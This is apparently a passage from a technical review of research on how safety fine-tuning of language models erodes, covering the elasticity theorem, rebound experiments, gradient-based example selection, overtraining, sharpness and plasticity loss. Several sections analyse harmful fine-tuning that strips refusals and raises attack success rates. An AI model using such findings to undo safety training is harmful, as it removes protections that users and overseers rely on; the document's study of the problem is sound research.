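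The factor $k$ is sound, but the directions of change depend on a further assumption. In an early version of the proof, both fits move in the same direction. In a later version, the fit to the safety data gets worse while the fit to the pre-training data improves. Both versions treat the three datasets as statistically unrelated, with the same heavy-tailed spread of common and rare responses.

On that assumption, the later version has the directions of change backwards. Unrelated new data dilutes the pre-training data, which slightly improves the fit to the safety data. In a simple case with $k = 10$, where each response has a relative weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability in each dataset, $\gamma_2$ falls by about 0.02 per unit of $l$ and $\gamma_1$ rises by about 0.002. The error arises because the proof drops a term as large as the small difference it keeps.

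The version on Peking University's project page avoids the problem by assuming that the pre-training data already includes some text like the safety data and some like the disturbance. The stated directions are then correct, because fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned in pre-training.

### Why the theorem does not predict rebound

finisky presents the rebound result as a match for the theorem's prediction, on the grounds that a model trained further from its starting point feels a stronger pull back. But the theorem describes what happens as the disturbance grows. To predict rebound, one has to hold the disturbance fixed and increase the safety data, which lowers both $l$ and $k$.

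The proof also gives the size of the change. For large $k$, the fit to the safety data worsens at a rate of about $C/k$ per unit of $l$, where $C$ depends on the shape of the data but not on the amount. The total damage is then

$$\Delta\gamma_2 \approx \frac{C}{k}\,l = C\,\frac{|D_2|}{|D_1|}\cdot\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} = C\,\frac{|D_3|}{|D_1|}.$$

The amount of safety data, $|D_2|$, cancels out. Suppose a model has seen a billion pre-training examples and the disturbance is always 100 examples.

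| | 1,000 safe examples | 10,000 safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| $l$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $k$ | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Change in safety fit relative to change in pre-training fit | about 1,000,000 times | about 100,000 times |
| Change in safety fit, $\Delta\gamma_2$ | $C \times 10^{-7}$ | $C \times 10^{-7}$ |

Ten times the safety data makes safety less fragile relative to pre-training, which is the measure the theorem uses, and makes almost no difference to its absolute fragility. Rebound does not follow from either measure. The spring analogy also suggests that more data makes safety more durable, since a larger safety dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

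The paper's advice fits this reading better than it fits the experiment. It recommends making the amounts of data for different training goals as similar as possible, because later changes do the most harm to goals with little data. For safety training, that would usually mean using more data.

The formula also fits poorly with the TinyLlama result. More pre-training raises $k$, so the safety data should lose more relative to the pre-training data, but the absolute damage, $C|D_3|/|D_1|$, should shrink. The longer-trained checkpoints instead lost their fine-tuning faster. Model size appears in neither $l$ nor $k$, so the theorem does not explain the Qwen result either.

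Much of the experiment falls outside the proof. The proof treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, so the order of training, the learning rate and the number of epochs have no effect. It requires $l$ to be far below 1, but a model trained on 1,000 safe examples and then 2,000 unsafe ones has $l = 2$. The proof is also about how well the model fits text, which is only loosely related to how safe its answers are.

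The proof also does not model opposite training, in which unsafe answers directly contradict safe answers to similar questions. A simple count of the contradictory examples would again suggest that more safe examples make the behaviour more durable. A model that copied the proportions in its fine-tuning data would give unsafe answers about 9% of the time after 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe examples, but only about 1% after 10,000 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

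Comparing the model to a stretched spring that snaps back is more promising, but it explains only part of the result. Suppose each batch of unsafe examples halves a model's distance from its base model. A heavily trained model that starts 10 units away moves back 5 units in the first batch, while a less trained one that starts 6 units away moves back only 3. The heavily trained model moves back faster, as in the experiment. But it is still further from its base after every batch (5 units against 3, then 2.5 against 1.5), so it takes longer to get back and never ends up worse than the less trained model.

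If each unsafe example removed a constant fraction of the remaining KL divergence, the number needed to reduce it from $D_0$ to 0.01 would be proportional to $\log(D_0/0.01)$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples would then have raised that number from 961 to about 1,040 for Llama, and from 923 to about 1,030 for Gemma. Instead, it fell to 729 for Llama and 598 for Gemma. The extra safety training must therefore have made each unsafe example more effective, and neither the theorem nor the spring analogy explains why.

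### What might make reversal faster

The reversal may have been faster after more safe examples because the safe and unsafe examples came from the same dataset. A model trained on 10,000 safe answers would already have learned more about the questions and the style of the answers than one trained on 1,000, so it would have had less left to learn apart from the change from safe to unsafe. This would also explain why rebound appeared when the IMDb training ran in the opposite order.

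Ji and colleagues consider a version of this idea, which they call transfer learning, and reject it using the resistance test. They reason that if familiarity helped, the second checkpoint should learn from the third more easily than the first did, because the second had seen more of the same data. They say the results do not support this, citing Alpaca as an example, but their losses mostly do support it. The second checkpoint had a lower loss than the first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three on safety data. Both exceptions were on Alpaca.

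The BeaverTails experiment lacks a useful control, a group of models trained on neutral answers in the BeaverTails style before the unsafe examples. If those models also became unsafe faster after training on more neutral answers, familiarity with the style would be a better explanation than anything specific to safety.

The effect could also come from the training settings. The number of weight updates probably rose with the number of safe examples, and the dose comparison does not test different learning rates. If longer training leaves a model at a sharper point in the loss landscape, the same learning rate in the second round would do more damage. A lower rate might then reduce or remove the gap between doses. That would still be brittleness, but it would depend on the fine-tuning settings.

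The models were much simpler than released chatbots. Ji and colleagues trained base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters directly on the safety data, without the large mix of general instructions that normally accompanies it. They also did not test benign fine-tuning on the BeaverTails models, so the experiment does not show whether a heavily safety-trained model loses more of its safety behaviour when a customer adapts it to ordinary work.

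The experiment measured safety as an average rating from a scoring model, whereas most later studies report an attack success rate. The same fall in an average could come from many slightly worse answers or a few very dangerous ones. The KL measurement doesn't depend on the scoring model, but a return to the base model's output probabilities does not itself measure harm.

This result does not necessarily conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that 1,000 safety examples gave slightly more resistance to harmful data than none, because the rebound experiment started at 1,000 examples. Some safety training could help and more of the same kind could then hurt, but the two studies used different attacks and measures, so their combined results cannot establish that pattern.

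### From whole datasets to single examples

There seems to be no published independent replication of the rebound test, successful or failed. A separate experiment also varies the number of training refusals directly, comparing 256 with 10,000. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) is the closest follow-up to the elasticity theory itself. It examines which individual training examples push a model back towards its pre-training behaviour.

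Bach and colleagues used the size of an example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. The gradient is large when the example's answer is very different from the one the model would have given. They expected examples with large gradients to undo the most safety training.

To test this, they fine-tuned the released chat versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. One copy of each model trained on the examples with the largest gradients, one on randomly selected examples, and one on examples with gradients near the median. Every copy trained on benign data with the same settings.

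| Model and training examples | ASR | KL from pre-trained model | KL from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 2.1% | – | – |
| Qwen, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 3.2% | – | – |
| Llama, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
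| Llama, medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety and left both models closer to their pre-trained versions, as elasticity would lead us to expect. But the Llama model trained on those examples had gone only a small part of the way back and was still much closer to its safety-trained version than to its pre-trained one.

Large gradients also produce large weight updates, which could harm safety whatever their direction. Bach and colleagues report that capping the size of the updates was not enough to fix the problem, which suggests that the content of the examples matters too. Many of the harmful examples came from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write more. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that answers in a model's own style do less damage.

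The evidence that these examples push specifically towards the pre-trained weights is weaker. In some parts of the final layer, larger gradients lined up better with that direction, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. In one part of Llama's final layer, large and medium gradients had nearly the same average alignment scores, 0.104 and 0.102. There was no effect in the middle layers.

These models all started with whatever safety training their developers had given them, so the results do not test rebound. They do suggest how the amount of safety training could matter. If more safety training moves a model's usual answers further from those in ordinary datasets, more examples in those datasets will have large gradients, and benign fine-tuning will do more damage. One could check this by giving copies of one model different amounts of safety training and measuring their gradients on Dolly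 before any further fine-tuning.

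## Longer pre-training and fragile knowledge: the OLMo experiments

In the rebound experiment, extra safety training made each unsafe example more effective, and the elasticity theory could not explain why. One possible reason, from research on pre-training, is that changes to a network's weights can do more damage the longer the network has trained.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that beyond a certain point, more pre-training improves a base model but makes it perform worse after fine-tuning. They call this catastrophic overtraining. Their experiments measured general knowledge and skill, not refusals, so they bear on safety training only by analogy.

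### Three trillion tokens and a weaker chatbot

OLMo-1B is an open model with 1 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute published checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and answers. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

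Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always improved performance. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion).

The damage depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, its image scores kept improving with more pre-training. But the longer-trained checkpoints lost more of their ability on text, and on one test of everyday physical reasoning they lost more than the extra pre-training had added.

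A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less prone to it, or this one may not have trained for long enough. The 1-billion-parameter model began to show it at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger model was trained on about 430 per parameter. If that ratio determines when the damage starts, which the experiment does not show, the larger model would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

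### Adding noise to the weights

Checkpoints from a single run are imperfect evidence, because later checkpoints have not only seen more tokens but also trained at a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text. In every run, the learning rate fell from the same peak to zero.

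The simplest test added random Gaussian noise to the model's weights, without any fine-tuning, and measured how much its perplexity on web text rose. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with more pre-training, an effect Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. More pre-training also lowers a model's perplexity before noise is added. At first, this benefit outweighs the extra damage from the noise, so a longer-trained model is still better afterwards. As pre-training continues, the benefit shrinks and the damage keeps growing, until the longer-trained model ends up worse. Perplexity after the noise therefore forms a U when plotted against the number of pre-training tokens.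 With more noise, the bottom of the U comes at fewer tokens.

Progressive sensitivity means that the performance a model loses when it is modified grows with further pre-training. Catastrophic overtraining means that its performance after modification also ends up worse than it would have been with less pre-training. A model to the left of the lowest point on the U-shaped curve shows only progressive sensitivity.

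Fine-tuning gave the same pattern as noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including maths, code and text classification. At a fixed learning rate, models pre-trained for longer forgot more, because moving their weights the same distance did more harm. That distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pre-training.

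A lower learning rate reduces the harm but can stop the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six tasks shown. For two of the six, it also worsened performance on the new task.

Springer and colleagues explain the U with a simplified model, a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. It also creates weights that noise can disturb, which adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. The net change is

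$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma).$$

Learning a strong feature helps despite the noise, but learning one weaker than $2d\gamma^2$ does more harm than good. The network learns weak features last.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related kind of instability among fine-tuning runs that were identical apart from a small disturbance. Longer pre-training made the runs more likely to end at similar solutions in small vision models, but sometimes made them less likely to in language models.

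### Distance and curvature

A short derivation links this sensitivity to sharpness. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss on pre-training text at weights $\theta$, and let fine-tuning change the weights by $\Delta$. For a small change,

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. After long pre-training the slope is close to zero, so the middle term nearly vanishes. The increase in loss, which is the forgetting, is then

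$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

Forgetting is half the curvature $\kappa$ in the direction of the move, times the squared distance moved. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, and doubling the distance quadruples it. Curvature in other directions has no effect, so a model could be extremely sharp in some directions and lose nothing, as long as fine-tuning does not move it that way.

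This formula can reproduce the U-shaped curve. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.20 after short pre-training, 3.00 after medium and 2.90 after long, and the curvature doubles from 2 to 4 to 8. After long pre-training, a move of distance 0.3 adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.09 \times 8 = 0.36$ to the loss, raising it to 3.26. The table gives the loss for each of these invented cases.

| Pre-training | Curvature | Loss before | After a move of 0.1 | After a move of 0.3 | After a move of 0.5 |
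|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Medium | 4 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.18 | 3.50 |
| Long | 8 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 3.26 | 3.90 |

The longest pre-training still gives the best model after a small move, but the medium length is best after a move of 0.3, and the shortest is best after a move of 0.5.

The formula holds only for small changes to a model's weights, and its predictions for larger changes have been wrong in both directions. When Springer and colleagues applied strong noise or fine-tuned small models to classify news, the loss rose much more than the formula predicted. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code and found that the formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred. Curvature therefore gives a rough idea of which model will forget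 more, but doesn't reliably predict how much it will forget.

### How a falling learning rate sharpens a model

Developers usually anneal the learning rate, meaning they lower it towards the end of pre-training, because this gives a better base model. Annealing may also be a main reason why long-trained models are fragile.

In the simple case of the curve $L = \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, which has curvature $h$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ takes the weight from $w$ to $(1 - \eta h)w$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$. This limit is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. In many networks, curvature rises during training until it reaches the limit and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Lowering the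 learning rate lets the curvature rise further. Language models are trained with more complicated methods than plain gradient descent, so the limit is only a guide for them.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated sharpness by adding noise to checkpoints of five language models. Two of these, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting under fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate, not to the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

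Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide more direct evidence because they varied the schedule themselves. They pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without annealing, and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The models without annealing had a higher loss before SFT but scored best after it, beating the best annealed model by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 points at the larger. For a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, the gap was 0.7 points. These gains are small, but they appeared in every setting the researchers tried. Annealing also made the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp as those trained without it.

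The number of tokens probably matters too. Springer and colleagues' small models all started and ended at the same learning rates, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so this does not completely separate the effect of token count from that of the learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues also found that, among models that had fitted the new data equally well, those fine-tuned at a higher learning rate had forgotten more. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had much the same effect as raising the learning rate. They describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones, which is roughly the opposite of loss of plasticity.

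The damage from overtraining also depends on how abruptly the data changes. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints while either shifting gradually from pre-training text to instructions or keeping some pre-training text in the mix throughout. Both methods reduced the damage. Careful fine-tuning can therefore limit forgetting even in a sensitive model, but this does little for safety because an attacker has no reason to be careful.

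### Training for the worst nearby weights

If sharpness causes forgetting, then making a model flatter should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Its goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon),$$

which means finding the weights $\theta$ for which the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ is as low as possible. Finding the true worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each training step works as follows:

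1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction, so that the loss goes up.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

A short distance from the bottom, the loss is much higher in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Training to reduce the loss at that point therefore favours wide valleys. Each step requires two gradient computations instead of one, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

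Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either SAM or AdamW, the standard method, and then fine-tuned them on five datasets. They compared models that had learned the new task equally well, so that any difference in forgetting could not be due to one model learning less. In their main example, they pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on StarCoder, a code dataset. Loss on pre-training text rose by about 0.5 with AdamW but only about 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset, probably because its data is closer to ordinary web text.

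Watts and colleagues compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning to check whether SAM helped only by slowing down pre-training, much as stopping early would. The SAM models still forgot less. They also had lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning.

SAM's advantage grew with the length of pre-training. Part of this growth may come from the learning rate, because Watts and colleagues used a lower peak rate for the longest run of the 60-million-parameter model (0.0003) than for the shortest (0.001). In their other experiments, models trained with a higher peak rate forgot less, even when the rate was high enough to make the base model worse. Shortening the annealing period also helped. Annealing over the last 20% of the run gave the best base model, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

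SAM also worked when Watts and colleagues used it only at the end of training. They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with either AdamW or SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of ten benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but it lost 31% less performance than the AdamW version when fine-tuned on MetaMath (a set of maths problems), 22% less on a second maths dataset and 35% less on Tülu-3. SAM brought no improvement on MusicPile, a collection of data about music, and they do not know why.

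The researchers also compressed both versions by storing each weight in 4 bits, which changes the weights without any training. The SAM version lost 40% less of its average score, but about four-fifths of that advantage came from the maths test GSM8K, where the AdamW version fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM version from 42.5 to 35.2. Across the other nine tests, the two versions were much closer.

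### The older dispute over flat minima

Researchers had argued for years about whether a flat minimum helps a network generalise, meaning perform well on data it has not seen, before they applied sharpness to forgetting. The intuition is that the loss on new data looks like the training loss with small random changes. If these changes slightly shift the valley around the minimum, a network in a wide valley is still near the bottom, while one in a narrow valley may be partway up the side.

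Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, supported this view with tests on six networks. They trained each network with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing a tenth of the data. All six large-batch versions did worse on new data, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and ended at much sharper minima. For one image classifier, the sharpness score was 925 with large batches and 9 with small ones.

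Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness depends on which weights are used to express a function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, $u$ and $v$, and has loss $(uv - 1)^2$. The weights $u = v = 1$ fit perfectly, and so do $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. Both versions produce the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. But the curvature with respect to $v$ is $2u^2$, which is 2 in the first version and 200 in the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same kind of rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp in a common class of deep networks.

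Later tests have given conflicting results on whether sharpness predicts generalisation. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison from 2020 in which sharpness-based measures predicted generalisation better than any others. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that measures designed to withstand rescaling predicted it poorly. Those tests were mostly on transformers, the type of network behind language models. In several cases, sharper models did better on unfamiliar kinds of data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that techniques known to improve generalisation, including SAM itself, often lead to sharper minima.

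Sharpness is more directly connected to forgetting than to performance on new data, because fine-tuning moves the weights, whereas new data only changes the loss around them. Sharpness measurements can still mislead, because rescaling the weights changes the curvature without changing what the network does. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that such differences in scale are common between models trained with different methods, so they could affect a comparison of SAM and AdamW. Watts and colleagues largely avoided this problem in one test by adding noise in proportion to the size of each layer's weights, so that enlarging one layer and shrinking the next would not have affected the result. The SAM models were still less sensitive to the noise.

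### From general knowledge to refusals

In the OLMo-1B experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Anthropic-HH and then measured its loss of general ability. Anthropic-HH is a kind of safety data, consisting largely of answers that people preferred for being helpful or harmless. The result is therefore closer to evidence that safety training can damage other abilities than to evidence that safety behaviour is itself easily damaged.

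The formula for forgetting applies to safety if $L$ is the loss on refusal examples instead of pre-training text. According to the formula, heavier safety training could then make refusals more brittle, but only under certain conditions.

The derivation holds only if the model finishes safety training near the bottom of the safety loss, where the slope is close to zero. This is plausible for Huang and colleagues' 50-epoch run, but less certain for Olmo 3, which had only two epochs of SFT. If the slope is not close to zero, the term the derivation dropped could make later fine-tuning more or less harmful.

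More safety training must also increase the curvature in the direction of later fine-tuning. The analogy is weakest here. Springer and colleagues saw sensitivity grow over billions or trillions of tokens, and safety training usually involves far fewer. If annealing is the main cause, the number of safety examples may hardly matter. A short run that ends with a learning rate of zero could leave refusals about as sharp as a long one. (Curvature may also help explain why fine-tuning weakens safety at all, but that is a separate question from whether the dose matters.)

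Some evidence comes from post-training itself. The RL method mentioned earlier, which looks for flat solutions, kept its reward better under later fine-tuning, and researchers have tried a method related to SAM to protect refusals. These results suggest that flatness helps post-trained behaviour last, but not that more post-training reduces flatness. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much of their post-training models kept after further fine-tuning, which is closer to the safety question than measuring general knowledge. Models with 135 million parameters kept more when some of the post-training data had already appeared in pre-training. The experiment changed when the models first saw the data, and it did not test safety.

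A rise in loss also may not change what the model does. The model may become less likely to refuse but still refuse, until a little more fine-tuning makes it answer. Small differences in curvature could therefore have no visible effect on the attack success rate, or a very large one. Harmful fine-tuning also differs from noise or training on code because it trains the model directly against refusing, so the curvature in that direction could be quite different from the curvature that Watts and colleagues measured.

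Progressive sensitivity, unlike the elasticity theorem, could explain why Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama checkpoints lost their fine-tuning faster after more pre-training. If the same change in weights affects a longer-trained model more, negative training should work faster on it, and TinyLlama is close to OLMo-1B in size and length of pre-training. Ji and colleagues' Qwen result fits less well, because the larger models lost their fine-tuning faster, whereas Springer and colleagues found overtraining in a 1-billion-parameter model but not in a 7-billion-parameter one.

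Even if all the conditions hold, heavier safety training would leave a model less safe only if the extra damage outweighed the extra initial safety, as with the U. This becomes more likely as the disturbance gets stronger. A heavily safety-trained model might therefore stay safer than a lightly trained one when a customer adapts it gently to ordinary work, yet end up less safe after a determined attack.

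## Thirty-two passes over the same data: when a model becomes hard to change

Work on sharpness suggests that heavily trained behaviour breaks easily. Loss of plasticity suggests the opposite, since a model that has become hard to train might keep its good behaviour.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of rigidity after training on mathematics. They ran SFT on one model for either 2 or 32 epochs and then applied RL. The 32-epoch version was slightly better before RL and clearly worse after it. The experiment did not involve refusals, so it applies to safety only by analogy.

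### Sixteen times as many passes

The base model was EvoLM-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and had not seen the test questions in pre-training. Both versions trained on the same 100,000 maths examples in the same order. To let over-training have its full effect, Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

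| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Output entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| First-try accuracy on MATH-500 | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra accuracy when allowed several tries | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Overall score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Overall score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The overall score combines five maths tests with three tests of science and general knowledge. RL added 7.9 points to the 2-epoch model and 4.9 to the 32-epoch model.

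Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when one token is certain. Suppose every token were a choice between two options. An entropy of 0.184 would then mean picking the favourite about 95.5% of the time, and 0.024 would mean picking it about 99.6% of the time. The 32-epoch model would depart from its favourite once in roughly 275 tokens, and the 2-epoch model once in 22.

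A fall to near-zero entropy, known as entropy collapse, matters for RL because RL learns by comparing answers. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a common RL method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem (eight, in the maths runs) and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight answers are the same, none scores above the average, so training has nothing to favour. The 32-epoch model was right slightly more often than the 2-epoch model on the first try, but given several tries it solved 27.0% of the problems, against the 2-epoch model's 30.5%. It therefore produced fewer occasional successes for RL to reinforce.

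RL does not readily restore the missing variety. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found that RL on maths mostly reinforces answers that the starting model was already likely to give. In the experiments, first-try accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer problems with 256 tries at each than they had before RL. RL rarely rewards a correct answer that the model almost never writes, so training does little to make that answer more common.

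Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks that involve tools, but the evidence there is weaker. After RL, the over-trained version scored only slightly lower overall (52.5 against 53.8). It did worse on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) and better on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1).

### Large gradients, small changes

During RL, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, yet its weights moved less and its score rose less. A large gradient normally suggests that there is a lot to correct, but Liu and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that over-training had left the model at a sharp point, where gradients do not lead to useful changes.

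The training method makes the paradox less strange. The maths runs capped the overall size of the gradient, and they used AdamW, which changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\gamma\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient became ten times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow tenfold, so the step would stay the same. The step size depends on whether successive gradients agree. Gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 add up to steady movement, whereas gradients of 10, −10, 10 and −10 mostly cancel out. Large gradients that point in conflicting directions are therefore a possible explanation for the pattern that Liu and colleagues saw.

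A consistent push in a harmful direction can thus do a lot of damage to a model at a sharp point, even when noisy pushes towards a better answer achieve little. Liu and colleagues measure loss of plasticity as a failure to improve.

### Going halfway back to the base model

Liu and colleagues then tried to restore plasticity without repeating the SFT. They first averaged the weights of the over-trained model with those of the base model:

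$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{32 epochs}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves every change that SFT had made. Next they found the tokens where over-training had changed the model's entropy the most, estimated which neurons contributed most to its confidence on each token, and reset the top 1% of neurons for each one to their base-model values.

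The repair initially cut the model's overall score from 10.0 to 5.4. After RL, the score rose to 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 of the model that had trained for only 2 epochs. Most of the improvement came from averaging, which reached 17.0 without the neuron resets. The repair also raised the 2-epoch model's score after RL from 17.0 to 17.6, but its average on the maths tests fell from 20.0 to 18.9.

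The choice between comparing gains and comparing final scores matters here. The repaired model gained 12.1 points from RL and the 2-epoch model gained 7.9, but most of that difference comes from the repaired model's lower starting score. Their final scores differ by half a point, which could easily be noise.

### Eight languages in a loop

Researchers have known for more than two decades that neural networks can lose the ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Dohare and colleagues, is often cited on the subject. In simple image tasks, the problem tended to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. One remedy from the same group periodically gives rarely active units new starting weights.

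Most of this work used small networks or artificial data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the table that stores the vocabulary. Each model read 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then began again with fresh English text, for up to 48 cycles.

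After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was still new to the model each time. The rate at which loss falls measures learning speed more directly than a final score would.

All eight models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest slowed right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The larger models at first learned it faster, presumably because knowing other languages helped. The slowdown was fairly small, and the researchers had to choose their test points carefully to separate it from differences between languages.

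The onset of the decline roughly followed a power law,

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models last longer in total but not per parameter. For 1 billion parameters, the law predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, fairly close to the 2.5 trillion at which Springer and colleagues' OLMo-1B began to suffer from overtraining. For 7 billion it predicts about 9 trillion. Both are long extrapolations from a largest model of 314 million parameters.

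Three of the smaller models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and they too became slower learners even though the data stayed the same. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting point, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in sequence. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so the annealing that Rofin and colleagues blame for overtraining cannot explain this result.

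Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find the cause of the plasticity loss. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity after the fifth cycle without a further rise in inactive units. Average weight size and changes in the attention layers did not reliably track the decline either.

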